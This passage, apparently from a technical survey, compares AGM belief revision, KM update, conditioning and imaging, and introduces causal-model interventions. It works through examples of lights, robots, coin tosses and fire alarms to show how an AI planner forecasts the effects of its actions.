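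Bonanno compares doxastic priority to a principle that Stalnaker proposed for "didn't" conditionals. When speakers evaluate such a conditional at a world they consider possible, the selected world should, where it can, also be one they consider possible. Closeness in this sense depends on people's opinions as well as on the lights. For example, world 1 is the closest to world 2 only because you think world 1 is possible.

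### One belief set or many

Pavlos Peppas and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in a different way in 1996. According to Bonanno, they proved that for any one consistent belief set and any AGM revision rule, there is an update rule that gives the same result for every input. They concluded that, for a fixed belief set, revising is "much the same as" updating.

A short construction shows why this is possible. Take the plausibility ranking that Grove's spheres provide for the belief set. Give each world the agent thinks possible its own closeness ranking, with that world first and all the others in the order of the shared ranking. There are then two cases:

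- If the input contradicts the agent's beliefs, every possible world leads to the same place, the most plausible worlds where the input is true. AGM revision selects those worlds too.
- If the input is compatible with the agent's beliefs, the possible worlds where it is true stay where they are. The others lead to those same worlds, because nothing ranks above them. The agent has only discarded the worlds where the input is false, as preservation and inclusion require.

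The imitation sends all the worlds that have to move to the same destination. It therefore loses what made update useful for actions, which was that update could send a world with the magazine on the floor to one place and a world with the magazine on the table to another. The imitation also works in only one direction. No AGM revision of your beliefs by "the light in B is on" can give the result for the robot's visit, because that result abandons the belief that the lights match even though the input is compatible with it.

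A planner's beliefs change over time. Suppose that on Monday it thinks worlds 1 and 2 are possible, as you did. By Tuesday it has looked into room A and found the light off, but it knows nothing about room B, so it thinks worlds 2 and 3 are possible. On each day it revises by "the light in B is on".

- On Monday, preservation requires it to end up with world 1 alone. An update rule that imitates this must send world 2 to world 1.
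- On Tuesday, preservation requires it to end up with world 3 alone. An update rule that imitates this must send world 2 to world 3.

Update rules are compositional, so an update rule maps world 2 to the same result whatever else the agent thinks possible. No single update rule can therefore match AGM revision on both days. The planner could keep a separate update rule for each belief set, but even four worlds give 15 consistent belief sets. Ten lights give 1,024 worlds, and the number of belief sets then has more than 300 digits.

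The AGM postulates do not connect the two days either. *Analytic AGM Revision* (Areces and Becher, 2012) points out that the postulates relate the results of different inputs to one belief set, but barely constrain how the results for different belief sets relate. Using any one AGM rule on Monday's beliefs and any other on Tuesday's still satisfies all eight postulates. Compositionality does constrain how the two days' results relate, and this has a practical benefit. If a planner is sure of a forecast under update, it can keep the forecast when it later rules out more worlds, because it had already considered the results for the remaining worlds. Under revision, Monday's planner is sure that if the light in B is on, the light in A is on too, but it has to discard this forecast as soon as it looks into room A.

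Areces and Becher also connect the rules by building a revision rule from the closeness rankings that update uses. They prove that for any fixed belief set, such rules match the AGM ones. When the belief set changes, their rule satisfies two further postulates that AGM lacks. It is closely related to a rule by Schlechta, Lehmann and Magidor based on distances between worlds, and Dalal's database rule is a simple example of that approach.

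Dalal's distance between two worlds is the number of lights that differ. For the photograph, the planner measures this distance from the whole set of worlds it thinks possible, so it arrives at world 1 on Monday and world 3 on Tuesday. For the robot's visit, it measures from each possible world separately, so world 2 leads to world 3 on both days. A planner can therefore store one set of distances for both tasks, but it must know which task it is doing.

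### Putting dates on the sentences

In *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems, Part II* (1999), Friedman and Halpern gave another reason to think the difference is superficial. As Eva and colleagues summarise the argument, whether the world changes depends on the language we use to describe it. "The light in B is on" can be false at noon and true at one o'clock, but the truth value of "The light in B is on at noon" never changes. An agent that dates all its sentences can therefore treat the history of the two rooms as fixed and learn more about it.

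Suppose the robot may or may not enter room B at half past twelve, and nobody else goes near either room.

| History | Lights at noon | Robot enters B? | Lights at one o'clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | both on | yes | both on |
| 2 | both on | no | both on |
| 3 | both off | yes | only B on |
| 4 | both off | no | both off |

You consider all four histories possible. A photograph taken at noon gives you the input "the light in B is on at noon", which leaves histories 1 and 2, so the light in A is on. Seeing the robot gives you the input "the robot enters B", which leaves histories 1 and 3, so at one o'clock either both lights are on or only B's is. Both answers are right, and AGM revision produced both by removing the histories that conflict with the input. Because the photograph and the robot now give you different inputs, you don't need a second rule.

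This is a good reply to the advice that revision suits a static world and update suits a changing one. Bonanno likewise notes that nothing in either set of postulates captures whether the environment is static, and he considers dated sentences a promising basis for a better theory. But dating the sentences solves only part of a planner's problem. If you also believe that the building's staff send the robot only into rooms that are already lit, history 3 is excluded from the start. If you then see the robot enter room B, you should infer that both lights were on at noon, and revision gives that answer.

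But suppose you control the robot and are deciding whether to send it into B. Your order would not follow the staff's policy, and it can't affect whether a light was on half an hour earlier. Revision by "the robot enters B" still leaves only history 1, so you would conclude that both lights were on at noon. Update gives a better forecast if the closest history has the same lights at noon. Update then replaces history 4 with history 3, and you forecast that the light in A may be off.

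Newcomb's problem has the same structure. Everyone agrees that the prediction came yesterday and the choice comes today, but adding those dates to the sentences does not settle whether supposing a choice should change our view of the prediction. Although dates prevent confusion between "was on" and "is now on", an agent can still treat its own action as evidence about the action's causes. Eva and colleagues find Friedman and Halpern's argument persuasive as an account of belief change, but they still distinguish revision from update when it comes to supposing.

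### From credences to plain beliefs

Eva and colleagues try to show that the distinction is real by comparing four rules at once.

| | Plain beliefs | Credences |
|---|---|---|
| Supposing that something *is* so ("didn't") | AGM revision | Conditioning |
| Supposing that something *were* so ("hadn't") | Update | Imaging |

The comparison of the columns uses a threshold t, greater than one half and at most 1. The agent believes X if its credence in X is at least t. When it supposes S in the "didn't" way, it accepts X if c(X | S), its credence in X conditional on S, is at least t. When it supposes S in the "hadn't" way, it accepts X if c(X // S), the probability of X after imaging on S, is at least t. We can then ask whether the accepted sentences obey the postulates for revision or those for update.

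Conditioning does not always obey the AGM postulates, even when the agent's beliefs are consistent and closed under logical consequence. Suppose the threshold is 0.8 and you have these credences about the two rooms:

- both lights on: 0.25
- both lights off: 0.55
- only the light in B on: 0.2

You believe that the lights match, because the probability that they do is 0.25 + 0.55 = 0.8. You have no belief about whether the light in B is on, so supposing that it is on is compatible with what you believe, and preservation requires you to keep believing that the lights match. But the supposition lowers the probability of a match to c(match | B on) = 0.25 / 0.45, or about 0.56, which is well below the threshold.

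This cannot happen if the threshold is low enough. Shear and Fitelson found the limit for preservation in 2019, and Eva and colleagues extended the result to postulate 8. The argument for preservation starts with an agent that believes X and whose beliefs are consistent, closed and compatible with S.

1. The agent does not believe "S and X are not both true", because together with X this would imply not-S. Its credence in that sentence is therefore below t, so c(S and X) is greater than 1 − t.
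2. If the agent believes S, closure requires it to believe "S and X" as well. Then c(S and X) is at least t, so c(X | S) is too, and X survives.
3. If the agent does not believe S, then c(S) is less than t. So c(X | S) = c(S and X) / c(S) is greater than (1 − t) / t.
4. The fraction (1 − t) / t is at least t whenever t² + t ≤ 1, which means t ≤ (√5 − 1) / 2, or about 0.618. So X survives in this case too.

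If the threshold t is no higher than 0.618 (the inverse of the golden ratio) and the agent's beliefs are consistent and closed, conditioning obeys all eight AGM postulates. Gärdenfors had shown in 1988 that it also obeys them when t = 1, so that the agent believes only what it is certain of. Conditioning still needs c(S) to be greater than zero. Both options have drawbacks for a planner. With t = 0.618, it may believe outright something that has more than one chance in three of being false, and with t = 1, it will have few beliefs about the outside world.

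Imaging matches update at any threshold, but only if the agent's beliefs are also consistent and closed under logical consequence when they include Stalnaker's conditionals. An agent fails this condition if its threshold is again 0.8 and it has credence 0.7 that both lights are on, 0.15 that only A's is, and 0.15 that only B's is. It believes that the light in B is on, with credence 0.85. Imaging on "the light in B is on" moves the probability of "only A's is on" to "both are on", which then has probability 0.7 + 0.15 = 0.85. So the agent also believes "if the light in B were on, both would be". These two beliefs imply that both lights are on, but the agent doesn't believe this, because its credence in it is only 0.7. Eva and colleagues prove that imaging obeys all nine postulates for update when the agent's beliefs include such consequences.

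They then show that imaging can violate AGM's preservation postulate whatever the threshold, even when the agent's beliefs are closed under Stalnaker's conditional. Their counterexample has the same numbers as the two rooms with an even split, where you have credence 0.5 that both lights are on and 0.5 that both are off.

| | Both on | Both off | Only B on | "The lights match" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
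| Credence now | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| After imaging on "B is on" | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| After conditioning on "B is on" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

At first you are certain that the lights match, so you believe it at any threshold. Your credence that the light in B is on is 0.5, which is below every permitted threshold, so you believe neither that it is on nor that it is off. Preservation therefore applies, but imaging lowers your credence that the lights match to 0.5, which is too low for belief.

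Conditioning can violate compositionality in turn. Suppose the threshold for belief is 0.9. Ann is certain that both lights are on. Ben has credence 0.98 that both are off and 0.02 that only B's is on. If they suppose that B's light is on, Ann still believes that both are on, while Ben believes that only B's is. Carl's credences are the average of theirs, so at first he believes that the lights match without believing either that both are on or that both are off. By compositionality, he should allow both Ann's answer and Ben's under the same supposition. But conditioning gives him a credence of 0.5 / 0.51, or about 0.98, that both lights are on, so he accepts only Ann's answer.

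For agents whose beliefs are closed in the required ways, conditioning and imaging differ only over preservation, postulate 8 and compositionality. This result supports the usual pairing of the rules, although the match between conditioning and AGM revision depends heavily on the threshold. It is also consistent with Peppas's theorem, because imaging can violate preservation but doesn't have to. If we used the selection function for the photograph, imaging would also give probability 1 to both lights being on, but we would then have to change the function whenever a change in credences altered which worlds the agent thinks possible.

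### Is AGM revision itself a theory of supposing?

Eva and colleagues treat AGM revision as a rule for supposing, though most of the literature presents it as a rule for learning. They follow Levi, who argued in *For the Sake of the Argument* (1996) that AGM is best seen as "an account of reasoning for the sake of the argument". Bonanno has defended this view in several recent papers.

One of Bonanno's examples concerns a colleague, Louis, whom he believes to be shy and afraid of social gatherings. Bonanno could not go to a big party yesterday, and he believes that Louis did not go either. If he supposes that Louis did go, he believes that Louis was anxious and soon left. He has not changed his mind about anything, since "Louis was not there" and "if Louis was there, he was anxious" both express his opinion of Louis. If he *learned* that Louis had been at the party, he might decide that Louis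 is taking medication for his anxiety or was never so shy, and in either case Louis may have stayed all evening.

In Bonanno's example about Louis, the input contradicts the initial beliefs, so AGM revision could give either answer, depending on the ranking. Bonanno (2026) tests preservation itself with a case in *Supposing and learning*. His neighbor held a shrimp-and-lobster party, and their friend Steve went. Bonanno believes, though not strongly, that Steve is allergic to shellfish, and he does not know whether Steve ate. Supposing that Steve ate, he believes that Steve got sick, as preservation requires. But if he learned that Steve ate, he might conclude that Steve has no allergy.

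Bonanno therefore proposes different postulates for learning. He keeps closure, success, consistency and extensionality, drops postulates 7 and 8, and replaces inclusion and preservation with two weaker requirements. The first is that learning what you already believe does not change your beliefs. The second is that if A is compatible with your beliefs and together with them implies X, then learning A must not lead you to believe not-X, though you may stop believing X.

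The weaker requirement fits conditioning better than preservation does. In the example with a threshold of 0.8, you stopped believing that the lights match, but you didn't start believing that they differ. More generally, an agent with consistent and closed beliefs who believes X can't come to believe not-X by conditioning on S, at any threshold. Step 1 of the argument above shows that c(S and X) is greater than 1 − t, and c(S and not-X) is at most 1 − t because the agent believes X, so X is still more probable than not-X after conditioning. An agent that learns by conditioning will therefore behave as Bonanno recommends in Steve's case, without the low threshold that AGM revision requires.

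In Bonanno's model, supposing uses a selection function and leaves the agent's belief state unchanged, while learning takes the agent to a new belief state, from which it can suppose again. A planner needs both. It supposes each action to choose one, and if that action fails, it learns that it failed and supposes the next actions from its new state. Bonanno lists plan failure among the AI tasks that require a theory of learning, which in his view AGM does not provide.

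Bonanno's characterisation gives both AGM revision and update a suppositional reading, so it does not establish that revision is the right rule for forecasting actions. He also leaves open how supposing differs from learning in decision-making. The Louis example resembles that of the robot and the lit rooms. If Bonanno believes that Louis goes to parties only when his anxiety has lifted, and doesn't know whether Louis went to one yesterday, he can reasonably suppose that Louis did and conclude, as preservation requires, that Louis was relaxed. But if Bonanno has the same beliefs about tonight, he should not expect Louis to be relaxed if he drags Louis to a party. Both are cases of supposing, but AGM revision suits only the speculation about yesterday.

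### Rules that include both

Some researchers have tried to combine the two approaches. Imaging can handle an input of probability zero, which makes it an attractive starting point for a probabilistic form of *revision*. *A Unifying Framework for Probabilistic Belief Revision*, by Zhuang, Delgrande and colleagues, cites Chhogyal and colleagues (2014) among those who have used imaging this way. Rens and Meyer have a similar aim in defining imaging broadly enough to include conditioning.

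Zhuang and colleagues instead represent an agent's beliefs as statements about probabilities, such as "the probability that the light in B is on is 0.5". To revise by a new statement, the agent finds the largest sets of its old statements that are consistent with the new one, keeps the statements common to the best of these sets, and adds the new one. They prove that a revision rule has this form if and only if it satisfies the first six AGM postulates, restated for probabilities. Conditioning and imaging both have this form but differ in which old statements the agent keeps.

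The even split between "both on" and "both off" shows how this works. The new statement is "the probability that the light in B is on is 1". Your old statements include these two:

- The probability that both lights are on equals the probability that the light in B is on.
- The probability that the light in A is off is 0.5.

You can't keep both, because the first now implies that the two lights are certainly on. If you keep the first, you get the result of conditioning. If you keep the second, you get the result of imaging, with probability 0.5 that only the light in B is on.

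Eva and colleagues showed that imaging can violate preservation, but it satisfies preservation here because Zhuang and colleagues count different things as beliefs. For Eva and colleagues, the agent believes that the lights match and has no belief about the light in B, so the supposition is compatible with its beliefs. In the system of Zhuang and colleagues, an agent with exact credences believes that the probability of the light in B being on is 0.5. The input that this probability is 1 contradicts that belief, so preservation does not apply. For such an agent, preservation applies only to inputs it is already certain of, and then neither rule changes anything. A designer using the common framework must therefore still decide which statement the agent should keep. For the photograph, it should keep the statement that equates the two probabilities, and for the robot's visit it should keep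 the statement about room A.

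## A coin toss: actions with more than one possible outcome

You are unsure of the result of the robot's visit to room B only because you don't know which lights are on. Now suppose a coin lies heads up on a table, and you are thinking of tossing it. You know the starting point, but you still don't know how the coin will land.

### When "heads or tails" changes nothing

Update takes an action's effect as its input, and the obvious description of a toss's effect is "the coin shows heads or tails". You already believe this, because you believe the coin shows heads now. By the stability postulate, updating by something you already believe changes nothing, so you predict that the coin will certainly show heads after the toss. The other three rules give the same prediction, because AGM revision has no belief to add or remove, and neither conditioning nor imaging changes credences when the input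 already has probability 1. Doherty, Łukaszewicz and Madalinska-Bugaj, in *The PMA and Relativizing Change for Action Update*, object that knowledge of the present then makes an unpredictable action predictable.

Minimal change also goes wrong when the effect isn't true yet. Say you hold a saucer over a chequered board and drop it, so that it touches a black square or a white square, and possibly both. Winslett's approach excludes an outcome if another outcome needs only some of the same changes. There are three outcomes to compare:

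- The saucer touches only black, which changes one fact.
- It touches only white, which also changes one fact.
- It touches both, which changes both facts.

Touching both colours requires every change that touching black requires, plus one more, so the approach excludes it and treats an inclusive "or" as exclusive. If you followed it, you would be certain that a saucer nearly as wide as a square won't touch both colours, although it almost always will.

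### Which postulates have to go

Herzig and Rifi (1999), in *Propositional belief base update and minimal change*, tested ten update operations from the literature against the KM postulates. Most of the operations violated most of the postulates. They mainly faulted the postulates, arguing that all but one of those violated were undesirable. They also held that an update by "A or B" should not rule out that A and B are both true. They found only two of the ten operations satisfactory.

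*Compositional Belief Update* (Delgrande, Jin and Pelletier, 2008) reports that Herzig and Rifi reject stability, superexpansion and reciprocity, consider primeness unimportant, and keep success, consistency preservation, extensionality and compositionality.

The coin example shows what is wrong with stability, but dropping stability alone would not help, because reciprocity leads to the same mistake. Suppose that updating by a logical truth, such as "it is raining or it isn't", doesn't change your beliefs. You then still believe that the coin shows heads, and so that it shows heads or tails. Updating by "heads or tails" leaves you believing every logical truth, including the one about rain. Since you believe each sentence after updating by the other, reciprocity requires both updates to lead to the same beliefs. You would therefore still believe that the coin shows heads after it has been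 tossed.

Doherty and colleagues give a counterexample to superexpansion. The book is on the table and the magazine is on the floor. You tell a robot to take the book off the table, or put the magazine on it, or do both. Afterwards you hear that there is something on the table. The magazine must be there, because otherwise the robot would have removed the book and left the table empty. The book may or may not be there too. But the result you ordered and the news are together equivalent to "the magazine is on the table", and updating by that sentence leaves the book where it was. Superexpansion therefore requires you to believe that the book is still on the table, although the robot may have removed it.

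These objections don't affect compositionality, the idea of working out the result for each world separately, because they apply only to the requirement that each world change as little as possible.

Doherty and colleagues replace minimal change with a simpler procedure. The agent gives up whatever it believes about the facts that the effect mentions, keeps its other beliefs, and adds the effect. For the saucer, it gives up "not touching black" and "not touching white", so all three outcomes remain possible. However, an effect can mention a fact needlessly. "The book is on the floor" is equivalent to "the book is on the floor and the magazine is on the table, or the book is on the floor and the magazine isn't on the table". An agent given the longer sentence would give up its belief about whether the magazine is on the table, for no reason. To prevent this, the procedure first removes every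 fact that makes no difference to whether the sentence is true.

This stripping gives the wrong result for the coin toss if the agent's language has the single basic sentence "the coin shows heads" and treats tails as its negation. The effect of the toss is then "heads or not heads", which is true whatever the coin does. Nothing is left after the stripping, so the agent concludes that the coin is still heads up. The procedure works only if the designer uses separate sentences for heads and tails, which allows a third possibility, such as a coin balanced on its edge.

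No rule that satisfies extensionality can avoid this. "Heads or not heads" is logically equivalent to "rain or no rain", so both must have the same result, and a toss that makes the coin uncertain would have to make the weather uncertain too. Delgrande and colleagues accept some dependence on wording in their own rule, which works through the update sentence part by part. Alternatively, a designer can list the worlds the toss can lead to from each starting world, instead of describing the toss by a sentence about its effect. The agent then considers possible every world listed for any world it considered possible before the toss, which keeps compositionality.

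### How an untossed coin would have landed

Imaging can take the action itself, "I toss the coin", as its input. This input doesn't specify how the coin lands, so the selection function has to determine the result. In Lewis's original version, the function picks a single closest world, where the coin shows either heads or tails. If you are certain of everything about the actual world, c(heads // toss) is therefore 1 or 0. If the function selects worlds by their resemblance to the present, it will pick one where the coin shows heads, which is the same mistake as with update.

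Schwarz considers a coin that stayed in his pocket. He argues that even someone who knew the whole physical state of the universe and all its laws could not say how it would have landed, because there is no fact to know. Original imaging treats one outcome as certain, and this error can cost an agent money. If tails pays $10 and a toss costs $4, tossing a fair coin is worth 0.5 × 10 − 4 = $1. Original imaging values the toss at −$4 or $6, depending on how the coin lands in the closest world.

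Someone who holds that there is always a single closest world can say that the facts about the world include how each untossed coin would have landed. Two worlds may then be physically identical and differ only in how the coin would have landed. You don't know which of them is actual, so you give each a credence of 0.5, and imaging yields 0.5 for heads. Schwarz finds no formal error in this, but he objects that the extra facts would be logically independent of whether the coin is fair. That leaves unexplained why anyone who knows the coin is fair must divide her credence equally between the two worlds.

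### General imaging

Gärdenfors's general imaging avoids the false certainty, because a world may divide its probability among several worlds. The shares from any one world add up to 1, and only worlds where A is true receive any. Then

c(w′ // A) = the sum over all worlds w of c(w) × (the share that w gives to w′).

If you are certain that a fair coin lies untossed on the table, the world where it does has probability 1. Imaging on a toss moves half of that probability to a world where you toss the coin and it lands heads, and half to one where it lands tails, so c(heads // toss) = 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. This calculation doesn't require a hidden fact about how the coin would land if tossed.

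A planner that is certain which world is actual can't store its forecast of 0.5 as the probability of the Stalnaker conditional "if I toss, it will land heads", because that probability would be 1 or 0. It has to store "if I toss, the chance of heads is one half" instead.

The rule is more useful when the agent is also unsure of the starting point. Suppose a robot has a coin that is either fair or bent, and a bent coin lands heads nine times in ten. The robot tosses bent coins more often than fair ones.

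| | Not tossed | Tossed, heads | Tossed, tails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Bent coin | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.2 |

Tossing a coin doesn't bend it, so the untossed worlds should pass their probability to worlds with the same coin. The fair one divides its 0.6 equally, and the bent one divides its 0.1 in the ratio nine to one:

c(heads // toss) = (0.1 + 0.6 × 0.5) + (0.09 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.58.

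Conditioning gives heads a probability of 0.19 / 0.3, or about 0.63, because it treats the toss as evidence that the coin is bent. With the same $10 prize for tails and the same $4 cost, the toss is worth 0.42 × 10 − 4 = $0.20 by imaging and about −$0.33 by conditioning, so the robot that conditions turns down a bet that is slightly in its favor.

### Where the shares come from

The robot could divide the coin's probability in the right ratio because it knew how often each coin lands heads. An agent that lacks such figures might divide the probability equally among the closest worlds. Eva and Hartmann (2017), in *Imaging Uncertainty*, describe a problem with equal division. Ettie has a credence of 0.4 that dinner is fish and chips, 0.2 that it is tofu and chips, and 0.4 that it is rice. She then sees her father peeling potatoes, which rules out rice. If she divides the 0.4 for rice equally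 between the other two meals, fish rises to 0.6 and tofu to 0.4. She no longer thinks fish is twice as likely as tofu, although she has learned nothing that favours tofu over fish.

Joyce proposed in 2010 that each world should instead divide its probability among the closest worlds in proportion to the credence they already have:

share that w gives to w′ = c(w′) / (total credence in the closest A-worlds to w).

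Two thirds of the 0.4 from Ettie's rice world now goes to fish and one third to tofu, which preserves the two-to-one ratio. Joyce reasons that when the closest worlds are equally similar, the agent still has its earlier grounds for thinking some of them more likely than others.

Applied to the two coins, these methods give different forecasts and different values for the bet on tails:

| How the untossed worlds divide their probability | Probability of heads | Value of the toss |
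|---|---|---|
| All of it to heads with the same coin (original imaging) | 0.89 | −$2.90 |
| Equally between heads and tails with the same coin | 0.54 | $0.60 |
| By the known frequencies for the same coin | 0.58 | $0.20 |
| By credence, among tosses of the same coin (Joyce) | 0.58 | $0.20 |
| By credence, among all tosses (Joyce) | 0.63 | −$0.33 |

The last row matches conditioning, and Eva and Hartmann point out that this always happens with Joyce's rule when all the A-worlds count as equally close. When each world has only one closest A-world, Joyce's rule is the same as original imaging. Lewis's formula for causal decision theory is also a case of Joyce's rule, in which the A-worlds closest to a given world are those in the same dependency hypothesis as that world.

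Joyce's rule therefore has the same drawback for planning as Lewis's formula. If the robot is certain that it won't toss, the shares are 0 / 0, which is undefined. General imaging with fixed shares still works in that case.

Joyce's rule does not always preserve mixtures either. Suppose one robot has credences of 0.5 for no toss, 0.4 for heads and 0.1 for tails, and another has 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05. Under Joyce's rule, with all tosses equally close, their forecasts for heads are 0.8 and 0.5, which average to 0.65. Averaging their credences first gives 0.7, 0.225 and 0.075, and so a forecast of 0.225 / 0.3 = 0.75. With fixed shares of one half, the forecast is 0.575 in either order. The order also makes no difference under Joyce's rule if the robots agree on the odds among the closest worlds, because averaging then leaves those odds, and so the shares, unchanged. Robots that differ only over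 whether somebody will toss the coin meet this condition.

### Averaging over chances

The philosopher Brian Skyrms, like Lewis with his dependency hypotheses, averaged forecasts over hypotheses about causes and chances instead of starting from closeness. In the version that uses objective chances, which Schwarz calls the expected-chance account,

c(C // A) = the sum over all numbers x of x × c(the chance of C given A is x).

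For the two coins, this is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.58. General imaging gives the same result because the formula comes from dividing each world's probability according to the chances in that world.

Schwarz, in *Imaging, counterfactuals, and expected conditional chance*, concludes from this flexibility that the imaging analysis is "fairly empty" until somebody specifies closeness. Imaging becomes conditioning if each world's probability moves to w′ in proportion to c(w′ | A), while supposing A changes nothing if the probability moves in proportion to c(w′). Gebharter, Feldbacher-Escamilla and Sikorski (2026), in *A causal theory of suppositional reasoning*, similarly complain that general imaging can turn any probability distribution into any other.

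Gärdenfors's own version is less empty, because the shares must not depend on the agent's credences, and both of Schwarz's examples break this rule. But the rule only connects the forecasts of agents with different credences. If a single agent is certain it won't toss the coin, suitable shares can still produce any forecast. The criticism therefore holds for forecasts about what untaken actions would lead to, which are what a planner most needs from the theory. Using the chances is one way to supply them.

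Chances are not always the right weights for an action's possible outcomes. Schwarz describes an agent who wins 1 point if a coin lands heads and loses 1 if it lands tails. The chances are equal, but the agent has good reason to be more confident of heads, perhaps because it can precisely control how it tosses. Suppose its credences are 0.63 for tossing heads, 0.27 for tossing tails and 0.1 for not tossing. Under Joyce's rule, heads has a probability of 0.7 if the agent tosses, so the toss has a value of 0.4. Under the expected-chance account, the toss has a value of 0. Schwarz thinks the agent should toss.

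Relying on chances is also misleading when the random event is already over. Suppose a fair coin landed heads and you had not bet. Provided that betting would not have disturbed the toss, you would have won if you had bet on heads, even though the chance of winning such a bet was one half just before the toss.

In another of Schwarz's cases, a cat spends the night in one of two laboratory rooms. The chance of a fatal dose of radiation is 0.99 in room 1 and 0.98 in room 2, and the cat survives unharmed. On the supposition that it stayed in room 2, the expected-chance account gives a probability of only 0.02 that it survived. But if the rooms were equally likely beforehand, the probability that it was actually in room 2, given that it survived, is 2/3. Under general imaging, the room-2 worlds can keep that probability. If the remaining 1/3 is divided between survival and death in room 2 according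 to the chances, the probability that the cat survives is 2/3 + 1/3 × 0.02, or about 0.67. This does not solve the problem with the bet, because you made no bet in the actual world, and the chances would still divide that world's probability equally between winning and losing.

These failures matter for a system that reviews its past decisions. A planner looking ahead can rarely have information about the outcome of a random process that hasn't begun. If it stores outcome probabilities, it can use them as the shares, which gives it a forecast even for an action it is sure it won't take.

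A planner without outcome probabilities has no equally good option. If it splits probability equally among the closest worlds, the result depends on how finely it divides the outcomes. For example, if the two-coin robot counts the coin landing on its edge as a third closest world, it has to give the edge a probability of 0.7 / 3, or about 0.23. Joyce's rule requires credences about the action's results and some credence that the action will happen. Averaging over hypotheses about the chances works if the planner can assign probabilities to those hypotheses. Otherwise, it can list the possible outcomes without assigning them probabilities, as the repaired forms of update do. It then knows that the toss will gain $6 or lose $4, but needs a further principle, such as avoiding the worst case, to decide whether to toss.

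### Actions that may not come off

All these forecasts suppose that the agent certainly performs the action. Eva and Hartmann, in *The Logic of Partial Supposition*, give the example of deciding to play football on Sunday, which bad weather or illness may prevent. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey suggested evaluating such a decision by supposing only that the action has some probability x below 1. He used conditioning for this. The natural counterpart for causal decision theory, called *Jeffrey imaging*, is

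c*(X) = x × c(X // A) + (1 − x) × c(X // not-A).

Eva and Hartmann show that this can give strange results. Say an unreliable robot serves refreshments, with a probability of 0.1 that it brings tea and biscuits, 0.05 that it brings only tea, 0.8 that it brings only biscuits, and 0.05 that it brings nothing. You consider asking for both, which would raise the probability of getting both from 0.1 to 0.11. To apply the formula, you also have to suppose that it does *not* bring both. The world with both then divides its 0.1 equally between "only tea" and "only biscuits", and the probability of biscuits is 0.8 + 0.05 = 0.85. So

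c*(biscuits) = 0.11 × 1 + 0.89 × 0.85 = 0.8665.

Asking for tea and biscuits has lowered the probability of getting biscuits from 0.9, even though getting both guarantees getting biscuits. On these numbers, this drop happens whenever the request leaves the probability of getting both below one third. Eva and Hartmann prove that no fixed choice of shares avoids such results in every case, and neither does Joyce's rule.

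They occur because Jeffrey imaging changes the agent's credences even when x equals its current credence in A. With x = 0.1, its credence in biscuits falls to 0.865. *On the dilemma for partial subjunctive supposition* argues that we must choose between leaving credences alone in that case and keeping the form of Jeffrey's formula, because only Jeffrey's own rule, which uses conditioning, does both. If setting x = c(A) changes nothing, then c(X) must equal c(A) × c(X // A) + c(not-A) × c(X // not-A) for every X. The first term must supply all of the credence in A-worlds, so c(X // A) must equal c(X | A).

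A planner can give up the formula and use the probability m that its attempt makes the difference:

c*(X) = m × c(X // A) + (1 − m) × c(X).

If the attempt has no influence, events unfold as they would have anyway. To raise the probability of "both" from 0.1 to 0.11, m must be 0.01 / 0.9, which also raises the probability of biscuits slightly, to 0.901. More generally, if A guarantees X, then c(X // A) = 1 and the attempt can't make X less likely. With fixed shares and a fixed m, this rule also preserves mixtures.

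Whether that is the right formula depends on what the attempt does to the action's ordinary causes. In an example by Gebharter and colleagues, the probability of a fire in an office is 0.005, and the alarm sounds in 98% of fires. Alice supposes that the alarm will sound with probability 0.8, for reasons unconnected with fire. Under their rule, the probability of an evacuation rises from 0.16 to 0.786 and the probability of a fire stays at 0.005. But the probability of a fire without an alarm rises from 0.005 × 0.02 = 0.0001 to 0.005 × 0.2 = 0.001. So "the alarm sounds or there is no fire" becomes less likely, even though it is true whenever the alarm sounds.

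Here the result is reasonable if a random trigger has replaced the fire detector, since one fire in five would then go unannounced. If the detector still works alongside the trigger, silent fires should become rarer, as they do under the formula with m. A planner therefore needs to know whether its attempt replaces the usual causes of an action or adds to them, which it can't work out from the credences and the probability of success.

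## Causal models: where closeness between worlds can come from

Alice's forecast for the office depended on whether the random trigger had replaced the fire detector or worked alongside it. An equation can record which. If the trigger has replaced the detector, then

alarm = trigger.

If both are connected to the alarm, then

alarm = detector or trigger.

The first equation gives a silent fire the same probability as before, 0.001. Under the second, a fire is silent only if the detector and the trigger both fail, so a silent fire has probability 0.005 × 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.00002. Neither calculation requires comparing how similar worlds are. Imaging and AGM revision both leave the designer to decide which worlds are close or plausible, and a *causal model*, a set of equations like these, is one way to work that out.

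### Equations and interventions

*From Causal Models To Counterfactual Structures* (Halpern, 2011) divides the variables of a causal model into two kinds. *Background variables*, which Halpern calls exogenous, get their values from outside the model. Every other variable has one equation, which computes its value from the values of some other variables. Those other variables are its *parents*, and the variables it influences, directly or through others, are its *descendants*. If no variable is its own descendant, the model is *recursive*. The background values then determine the values of all the other variables, because we can compute each variable after its parents.

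The robot in its dock needs one background variable, the alarm, and three equations:

- robot leaves = alarm sounds
- corridor is blocked = alarm sounds
- robot is charging = robot does not leave

An *intervention*, written do(X = x), sets X to x by replacing the equation for X with X = x and leaving all other equations unchanged. Pearl (2017), in *Physical and Metaphysical Counterfactuals*, calls this a "mini-surgery" on the model and identifies it with Lewis's small miracle.

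If the robot supposes that it leaves, it drops the first equation. The alarm is still silent, so the corridor is clear by the second equation, and charging stops by the third. Both forecasts are right. The emergency ranking gave the wrong forecast for the corridor, and Parikh's rule gave the wrong one for charging. The technician who finds the dock empty has not intervened, so he keeps all three equations and infers that there is an alarm. The robot's certainty that it will stay causes no problem, because solving the equations never requires dividing by the probability that it leaves.

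### Interventions as imaging

A designer often knows which variables influence which, and how often they go together, but not the exact equations. Pearl gives a formula for that case. Let z stand for the values of all the variables that X does not affect, and y for the values of those it may affect. Then

c(x, y, z | do(X = x)) = c(x, y, z) / c(x | z),

and worlds where X has any other value get zero. In a recursive model with independent background variables, the parents of X carry all the information that z contains about X. We can therefore divide by c(x | parents of X) instead.

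For the robot choosing between the lift and the ramp, the only parent of the choice is the battery. The robot takes the lift in three quarters of the low-battery cases and one sixth of the full-battery cases, so

c(low and lift | do(lift)) = 0.3 / (0.3 / 0.4) = 0.4

c(full and lift | do(lift)) = 0.1 / (0.1 / 0.6) = 0.6.

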